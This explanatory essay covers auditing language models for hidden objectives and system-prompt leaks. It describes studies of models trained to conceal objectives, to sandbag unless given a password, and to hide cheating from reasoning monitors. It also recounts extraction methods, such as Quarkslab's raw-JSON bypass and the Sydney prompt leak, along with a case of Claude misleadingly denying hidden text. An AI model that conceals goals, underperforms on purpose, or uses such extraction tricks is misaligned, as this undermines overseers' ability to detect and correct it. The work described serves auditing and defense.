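AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models have biases. One might give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are better. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different kinds of access then tried to discover its objective.

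Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Some of the evidence came from inside the model. At each token, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable topics. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning in that study had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

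The experiment showed that people can find this kind of hidden objective, but because it involved one model and four teams, it gives only a rough idea of how often they would.

### A word, an instruction and a belief about the user

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a language model as the auditor, which let them run thousands of trials. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

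- **A word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- **An instruction.** Each question comes with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences. The model follows it but refuses to decode it.
- **A belief about the user.** The model gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. The auditor had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction.

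When the models answered ordinary questions, information about their internal activity helped the auditor in most settings. Useful sources included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts the activity partway through a model into the words the model seems to be heading towards. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of information from the models before their secret training. This helped only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

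The results were different when the researchers asked directly for the secret. In the best techniques, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. The second technique may work because a model learns to keep the secret when it speaks as the assistant, but not when it imitates a user.

| Secret | Controlling part of the conversation | Reading internal activity |
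|---|---|---|
| Word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| Instruction | Over 90% success | Some improvement |
| User's gender | Over 90% success | Some improvement |

Other techniques did little in any setting. These included adding random noise to the models' internal activity and showing them many examples of an assistant giving away secrets.

Questioning worked better here than inspecting the model's internal activity. A model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret was present in that activity during only some of the refusals. The word was the hardest secret to extract because training had strongly suppressed it in English. The auditor succeeded notably more often when combining control of the conversation with a request for the word in another language.

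The 90% figure doesn't apply to a customer using a chat window, because the customer can't write the model's side of the conversation. It also depends on the auditor knowing what kind of secret to look for. An auditor who knew only that the kettle shop's assistant might be hiding something would have a much harder task.

### Loyalty to one politician

To measure how much this knowledge matters, Lamerton and Roger audited their politically loyal models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They questioned the models in five ways: asking directly about the loyalty, supplying the opening words of an answer, supplying the opening words of private notes, letting the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

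| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by method and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | 0% to 33% |

The 17% was five answers out of 30, all from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. For each model, detection at level 4 averaged between 3% and 6% across the five methods.

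There were no detections in the 1,350 answers that the three models gave at the three lowest levels. Each model gave 150 answers at each level, so its true detection rate at any one of these levels could still be as high as about 2%. No detections in 30 answers is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 11%.

Knowing the activating condition didn't help the auditors at level 3. The loyalty appears only when the user's extreme views would help a particular politician, and these auditors didn't know which one. Auditors using the five methods also mostly asked the models about their loyalty instead of imitating a user who would activate it.

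The researchers therefore also used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and acts them out over several messages. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the three lowest levels. At level 5, where Petri had instructions to play angry supporters of the politician, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model.

These conversations also produced many false alarms. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its 20 conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. Under the five questioning methods, no false alarms remained for the original models after people checked the results. Across all the models, an automated judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, 35 of them wrongly.

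An auditor can reduce false alarms by comparing politicians. When the auditor knew both the condition and the name, the five methods detected loyalty to the right politician in 18% of 50 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, and to four other politicians in 4% to 8%. But a systematic search of 100 politicians under 10 possible conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 20,000 conversations, and it would still fail if the right combination was not on the list.

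### Looking at the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They made three more datasets by mixing poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, with ordinary chat. The poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of each dataset. Models trained on these datasets were still loyal in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations meant to activate the loyalty. Even when the politician was named, no questioning method detected the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30.

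The researchers then had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Given the highest rating | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in the samples, but this matters less than it would in an audit by questioning, because the auditor can identify both the politician and the condition from a single poisoned conversation. The auditor can then read more of the data.

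This result probably depends on how alarming the planted behaviour was. A conversation that encourages political violence stands out. Recommending a decent kettle to someone buying a gift looks ordinary, so to notice the kettle shop's rule, the monitor would have to compare many conversations and see that the model kept recommending the same brand. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to plant a behaviour using data that looks harmless.

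### AI investigators with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, to compare auditing methods on the same secrets. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

An AI investigator, usually given one extra tool, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses at its secret. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated it 16 times for each model and tool.

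| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Control of part of the conversation, or plain text outside the chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made a large difference because the investigator used the techniques badly on its own. In two thirds of the audits where the investigator could have used plain text, it never did. Steering, which adds a pattern associated with honest answers to a model's internal activity, made matters worse. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

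The most effective tool also depended on the secret. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and ordinary chat revealed this in one of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised the number to eight by revealing features related to AI governance, and a helper model that wrote the openings of replies raised it to 15. Another model favoured Anthropic's researchers, and no tool for reading internal activity helped to uncover this. The secret was revealed when the model wrote messages as a user, because many of its imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

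This last technique may help auditors find conditional rules, since it can reveal the trigger without their having to guess it. If the kettle shop trained its assistant on thousands of conversations with gift-buyers, an auditor who asks the assistant to write customers' messages might get suspiciously many from gift-buyers.

How a model learned its secret mattered as much as the tool. The researchers taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They also used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained with documents and the weaker method to 22.2% for those trained with conversations and the stronger one. In this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

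All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses, so these success rates are weak evidence about false alarms. If an auditor gave a company a list of ten possible secrets, at most one of them real, the company would have to do a lot of checking.

### Asking a model to report on itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of versions of one language model, each with a known planted behaviour, to train an introspection adapter. This small set of extra weights makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. The researchers then attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which had learned different behaviours in different ways.

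The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool for reading internal activity. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point.

The adapter also raises many false alarms. When attached to a model without a planted behaviour, it tends to report behaviours from its own training examples. In one test, it reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers from two models that were doing so, only about twice the 15.8% rate for models that were not.

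Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model that exploited its grader. The replica had 52 habits that served the objective of raising its score. It disclosed two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never disclosed the objective. Since different objectives can produce the same habits, an auditor who knew the disclosed habits would still have to work out which objective they served.

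Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used a model's training data to build an adapter for that model. The new adapter detected all seven behaviours they planted, while the general adapter missed some and reported wrong ones instead. The new adapter also roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours. It worked even on a model whose misbehaviour had spread well beyond its training data, which someone who read only the data would not have predicted. However, an auditor needs both the weights and the training data to use it, so the operator has to cooperate.

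### An audit that included innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the most adversarial of these experiments. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team produced five models. Two of them performed below their true ability unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. To mislead the auditors, the team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

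A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models and examining their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

Questioning failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. The auditors had more success with probes, simple detectors for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, in this case one associated with deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but odd behaviour in models that weren't sandbagging also triggered them, and the auditors didn't know which detections to trust.

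The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because the training reveals the ability either way. Such training doesn't help with the kettle shop's rule, because there is no hidden ability to restore.

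### Do auditors need white-box access?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, along with outside information such as the training data. Later experiments, particularly those on political loyalty and sandbagging, support their claim about the limits of questioning. There is weaker evidence that auditors learn much more by reading a model's internal activity.

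Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test to isolate what inspection adds. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these pieces. A third of the models explained their decisions honestly, a third were not trained to explain them, and a third gave confident but false explanations. An AI system then saw ten random decisions by a model and tried to predict its other decisions.

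| What the predictor saw | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses the model's internals to estimate how much each piece of information affected a decision. It was the most useful inspection method in the test, and it helped even when the model's explanations were false. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens mostly detected which information the model had been given, whether or not the rule used it.

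The test may understate how well questioning works, because the predictor could not choose the ten decisions. An auditor who could choose them might change one piece of information at a time and see whether the answer changed. This would provide much of what relevance patching provides. In a real conversation, though, the auditor has no list of ten items to vary.

The best argument for giving auditors the weights may therefore be that it lets them do more than read internal activity. They can train the model on a few examples, attach an introspection adapter or compare the model with an earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues found that the strongest results from inspection generally required such a comparison. An outside auditor can make that comparison only if the operator hands over the earlier version or built its product on a public model.

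Even full access does not guarantee that auditors will find a secret, because some cryptographic backdoors provably cannot be detected by examining the weights. The models in these experiments contained no cryptography, and the auditors still missed many of their secrets. Access to training data looks like the most useful addition when an operator has deliberately trained a secret into a model. The operator can grant this access under a confidentiality agreement to keep the data from competitors.

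### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model has to think about its secret to act on it, an auditor who can read this text may find the secret there. The experiments above provide little evidence of how well this works. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and they acknowledge that this ruled out detecting it through written reasoning. Lamerton and Roger tried to make their models continue a set of private notes, but this revealed nothing until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition.

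A model's written reasoning is useful only if it includes what drives the model's answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

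An operator could use such a penalty to hide a secret. If the kettle shop penalised its assistant whenever its reasoning mentioned the favoured brand's commission, the assistant might learn to omit the commission from its reasoning while still recommending the brand. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of that reasoning during training.

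Models' visible reasoning may also be getting weaker as evidence without anyone intending it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

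### Planted secrets and secrets that arise in training

All of these success rates come from secrets that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Such training can leave unusually clear traces. In an earlier version of Cywiński and colleagues' experiment, for example, reading internal activity was unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. This advantage disappeared after they added ten unrelated conversations to the training data for each one that taught the secret.

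Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military conversations. Within each group, the models showed the quirk about equally often but had learned it in different ways. The researchers then looked for the quirks using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

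The oracle's accuracy averaged 41.1% on models that had learned the quirk directly, 16.3% on models that had learned it from another model's answers, and 10.8% on models whose quirk the researchers had worked into a normal stage of chatbot training. That last method is probably closer to how an unplanned habit would develop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the usual training examples makes quirks easier to find. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find, so the remedy Cywiński and colleagues used may not always be enough.

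Planting a secret can also change a model in unintended ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model keeps its general abilities. According to its survey, Marks, Cywiński, Szablewski and their colleagues all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but did not report whether the models could still chat as well as before. If the models could not, an auditor might be detecting damage from the training rather than the secret. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would also help find natural ones.

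Other differences could make planted secrets harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers came from a team trying to defeat the auditors, whereas a model that learned to sandbag by accident would not have been prepared so carefully. Such a model might also reason about its strategy in writing, where an auditor could read it. However, a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might resist the training that easily restored the planted sandbaggers' abilities.

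## What has leaked from deployed products and how operators respond

When a secret leaks from a commercial product, usually only the company knows whether outsiders got it right, and companies rarely confirm more than part of it. Researchers who plant a secret themselves can check an auditor's answer against it.

### Sydney and Grok

In February 2023, just after Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to its first users, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to ignore its instructions and print the text at the start of the conversation. The text included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same rules by posing as a developer. Microsoft told The Verge that the rules were genuine and that it was still changing them. The company did not release the complete prompt, so outsiders could not check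 the copies word for word.

The agreement between the two students is better evidence than the agreement Zheng and colleagues measured with JustAsk, because a chatbot making up its answers would be very unlikely to tell both students that its name was Sydney.

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering questions on the social network X about unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users concluded from these answers, without having to extract the prompt, that someone had changed Grok's instructions. xAI then said that an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the answers around the clock.

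In this case users discovered the rule, but not its wording or objective. xAI's statement did not include the altered text, name the person who changed it or explain why.

The change was easy to notice because it affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If the instruction had applied only to questions about the country, Grok could have given the same slanted answers, and users might have blamed its training data.

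Three months earlier, users had opened Grok's written reasoning and found another instruction, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

### Training text that Claude Opus 4.5 could recite

If a developer fine-tunes a model on a written description of the policy, users may be able to recover that text. In November 2025, Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt, and its answer mentioned an unfamiliar document about the model's character. Repeated requests produced almost the same text each time. Weiss then gave several copies of the model the opening of the document, let them continue it, and kept the continuations they agreed on. The result was about 14,000 tokens long.

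Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said the extracted versions were not always accurate but most were fairly faithful. In January 2026, Anthropic published a revised and longer document, which it calls Claude's constitution. Because the published text differs from the one Weiss recovered, outsiders cannot use it to count the errors in his version.

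This recovery probably depended on how Anthropic trained the model. If the kettle shop trained its assistant on a memo explaining which brand to favour, the assistant might later recite the memo. It would have no memo to recite if the shop trained it only on sample conversations in which gift-buyers end up with that brand.

### The Claude Fable 5.2 prompt

Anthropic has not confirmed a much larger leak from November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published the complete system prompt of Claude Fable 5.2 about two hours after the model's release. It was the third such leak in five months. The figures for the September leak come from an earlier 凤凰网 article, *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026).

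| Model | Characters in the leaked text | Characters Anthropic published | Tools in the leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | about 120,000 | – | 18 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | over 275,000 | about 27,000 | 46 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 953,659 | 31,881 | 128 |

The Fable 5.2 leak is 30 times as long as the official text, but this ratio exaggerates how many rules Anthropic left out. According to 凤凰网, only about 196,000 of the leaked characters are rules on behaviour, memory and safety. Another 330,000 describe tools the model can use, and 428,000 are 44 manuals for particular tasks, such as booking a restaurant table by phone. Pliny also reportedly took the text from Claude Code, while the official prompt comes from the chat product.

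Anthropic says in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats.

Outsiders have little to check the leaked text against. Anthropic's official prompt for Fable 5 shares a passage with the text leaked in June. One would expect this overlap from a genuine leak, but a forger could also have copied the passage.

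Some of the alleged contents would matter to customers. 凤凰网 reports that the prompt includes a line stating that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise accelerator kernels, the low-level programs that run AI calculations on specialised chips, and that it tells the model to be less confident about such work. The site calls safety a pretext and argues that Anthropic wanted to stop others from using Claude to speed up their own AI training. Even if the line is genuine, it could not settle the dispute over Anthropic's motive. Customers could test how well the model writes kernels, but a poor result would not show that Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

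### A support assistant that kept its prompt secret

In November 2026, the security company Quarkslab described a support chatbot that protected its prompt but disclosed almost everything else. A customer had hired Quarkslab to attack its chatbot before release. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports that the first 129 attempts, all of which asked the chatbot to reveal something about itself, failed.

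The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and asked it to present its answers in a machine-readable format. This worked on the second attempt. After more than 200 attempts in total, they had obtained the names of the system's components, the requests it sent to its tools, its safety classifier's verdicts and internal procedures for support staff, but not the system prompt.

El Yadini explains that the protection, written into the system prompt, checked the question but not the answer. An ordinary question about an insurance claim therefore did not trigger a refusal, even when the answer included raw data from a tool. To show how this worked without exposing the customer, Quarkslab built a simplified copy with a fictional health insurer. The copy does not show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

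A leak like this could be more useful to an auditor than the prompt. The kettle shop's assistant, for example, may look up products in a database that lists the commission on each kettle. If the assistant passed on the raw entry, the auditor would learn of a possible motive that the prompt might not mention.

### Copying by paying customers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. The same month, Google described a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models to try to copy their reasoning.

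Paying customers can collect examples of a system's behaviour even when its prompt is confidential and its weights are hidden. An operator can close the accounts of customers who do this, but it can't take back the answers they already have.

The figures do not show how good the copies were, and they concern abilities a model displays constantly, such as programming and reasoning. But at this scale, even a rule that affects one in 200 typical conversations would appear about 80,000 times, which might be enough for a copy to learn it.

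### Secrets that never came out

These cases show that secrecy can fail, but not how often. Nobody knows how many prompts people have tried and failed to extract, and a secret that nobody suspects leaves no record. If a popular chatbot contained a backdoor with a signature check, the public record would probably look the same as it does now.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the security organisation OWASP (2026) ranked the risks of applications built on language models by combining a vote among practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public databases. Practitioners put prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into text that a model reads, in first place. Ranked by incidents alone, it would have fallen outside the top ten. OWASP believes the databases contain few successful attacks because defences are good. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if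 most victims never noticed the attacks.

Leaks are also biased towards secrets that consist of text someone can post online. A tendency to favour one kettle brand would attract much less interest than a 950,000-character file, and establishing it would take over a thousand answers.

### Designing for a leak

OWASP advises developers to assume that users will find out what is in the system prompt. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that the prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It adds that attackers who never see the wording can work out many of the restrictions by using the product.

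One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt sets a daily transfer limit of $5,000. If only the model enforces the limit, someone who learns about it can try to talk the model into an exception. A customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it if the bank's payment system enforces it.

The 2026 list replaces "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure", which covers everything the model reads that the user does not see. According to Invicti, this includes tool descriptions, retrieved documents and developers' instructions. The severity ranges from negligible to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the information. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a prompt containing a code for premium customers. Someone who extracts the code can pose as a premium customer, because the application accepts the code instead of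 checking the account.

Operators can therefore make leaks less harmful by keeping passwords and access rules in ordinary software that the model can't read or overrule. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, its founder, Steve Wilson, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and placing enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

This advice works well for credentials but less well for a secret rule. The kettle shop could move its brand preference into a separate program that ranks the products before the assistant sees them. No question could then make the assistant recite the preference, but customers would still get the same recommendations, and an auditor could measure them in the same way.

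### Filters, hidden logits and query limits

Quarkslab's test shows why operators should check answers as well as questions. El Yadini considers filtering the output the only reliable fix, though how well it works depends on what the filter is designed to detect.

Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, gave an open language model an invented company policy in its system prompt, in a block labelled as developer instructions, in a retrieved document or in a tool description. The model never mentioned the policy when answering 20 ordinary requests. In response to 20 other requests for the policy, it correctly gave at least two of the three facts in 19 cases. The policy's location made little difference.

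The policy also contained a code, but a filter searching for its exact characters would have caught only ten of the 19 leaks. In the other nine, the model had added formatting marks to the code, which a person would barely notice. A better filter could ignore such marks, but it would still have to recognise a paraphrase of the policy.

Even this would not stop every leak. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that answers can contain statistical traces of hidden text without repeating any of it.

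Operators can also return less information with each answer. After Carlini and colleagues used logits to extract a layer of commercial models, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. These changes protect the layer but not the prompt or the model's behaviour.

Query limits affect auditors and copiers differently. In Anthropic's case, the copiers spread 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, fewer than 700 per account, so a strict limit might have inconvenienced ordinary customers more than the copiers. An auditor with one account who needs 1,100 answers to detect the kettle shop's constant bias would take 11 days if the shop allowed 100 questions a day.

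Monitoring can be more selective. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends that operators record use across accounts and sessions so they can recognise suspicious patterns. But an honest auditor who asks the same question hundreds of times may look like someone trying to copy the system, and an operator with something to hide can use that resemblance as an excuse to block both.

The easiest measure is still to tell the model not to reveal its prompt, although this made little difference in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. It may deter casually curious users, which is probably all many operators need. 0DIN's *Security boundary*, a guide to AI vulnerabilities, rates prompt extraction as low in severity but notes that some companies want to protect a competitive advantage.

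### Publishing the prompt

An operator can also publish its prompt instead of trying to keep it secret. Anthropic began publishing Claude's prompts in August 2024, as Benzinga reported in *Google, Amazon-Backed OpenAI Rival Anthropic Releases System Prompts That Run Claude*. xAI began publishing its own prompts after the Grok incident.

Publishing system prompts is most useful when outsiders can compare versions. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a history of Anthropic's prompts to find changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section in September that forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics or draw well-known characters. The motive for the rule isn't in the published prompt, so readers have to guess it. Willison doubts it was a coincidence that news of two music publishers suing Anthropic had appeared only days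 before.

According to an automated summary in Willison's collection, Anthropic had also dropped explicit rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude. Users could hardly have noticed this by chatting, because they would have had to compare many conversations from before and after the change, and the model had changed at the same time.

Published prompts can also look complete when they aren't. Willison noticed that the new prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, but Claude still described detailed rules for using it. When Willison asked where the rules came from, Claude replied that its core prompt was followed by blocks of text for particular features and tools, which Anthropic does not publish. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this account agrees with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

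A customer also can't confirm that the product uses the published text unless the model's weights are public and the customer can run a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues.

### Declining to answer and denying the secret

OWASP's guidance is about security, so it covers what developers should keep out of a prompt but not how a model should reply when someone asks about the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for those replies.

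OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, treats the contents of system and developer messages as privileged, so a model should not reveal them just because the user asks. But the rules also forbid the model to lie to the user, even if a developer tells it to. The model can therefore refuse to show its prompt, but it should not deny having one.

Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt or say which company's model a product uses, but it does not allow Claude to lie about either. Claude may therefore work under another name, but it should not deny being Claude.

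The kettle shop could therefore tell its assistant to keep the brand preference confidential. If a customer asked whether it had been told to favour any brand, the assistant could reply that it can't discuss its instructions, but it could not honestly answer "no".

Anthropic has applied the same principle to facts about its own business. In June, it suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls. In a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt that Willison (2026) quoted in August, the company instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if someone asks and not to deny it.

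A model may fail to follow such rules reliably. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny hid the sentence "I like turtles" in a part of the message that normally carries a technical setting. Claude replied twice that it had received only a blank message. When Pliny then asked it to guess his favourite animal, it answered "turtle". Claude may have meant only that the normal part of the message was empty, but its replies still misled the user about the hidden text before its guess revealed it.

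### What users need to know

Operators have legitimate reasons to keep some instructions confidential. A competitor could copy a carefully written prompt, and a fraudster could use a list of warning signs to avoid detection. Customers lose little by not seeing either.

A commission is different because it affects how much a customer should trust the recommendation. Customers can't be expected to notice the steering, since most participants in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not. It also doesn't help them much if the assistant admits that it has instructions it won't share. Almost every commercial assistant has such instructions, so the admission gives customers no reason to suspect a commission.

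Company rules only partly deal with this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a promise never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, but this does not bind a kettle shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models. OpenAI sets some hard limits that developers can't override, but they mostly concern serious harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. It is not obvious whether recommending a decent but slightly overpriced kettle would break that rule.

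The shop could resolve most of the conflict by telling customers which brand earns it a commission. It would not have to publish the prompt, and a competitor would learn very little. The shop might sell fewer of that brand's kettles, but only because customers could now take the commission into account.
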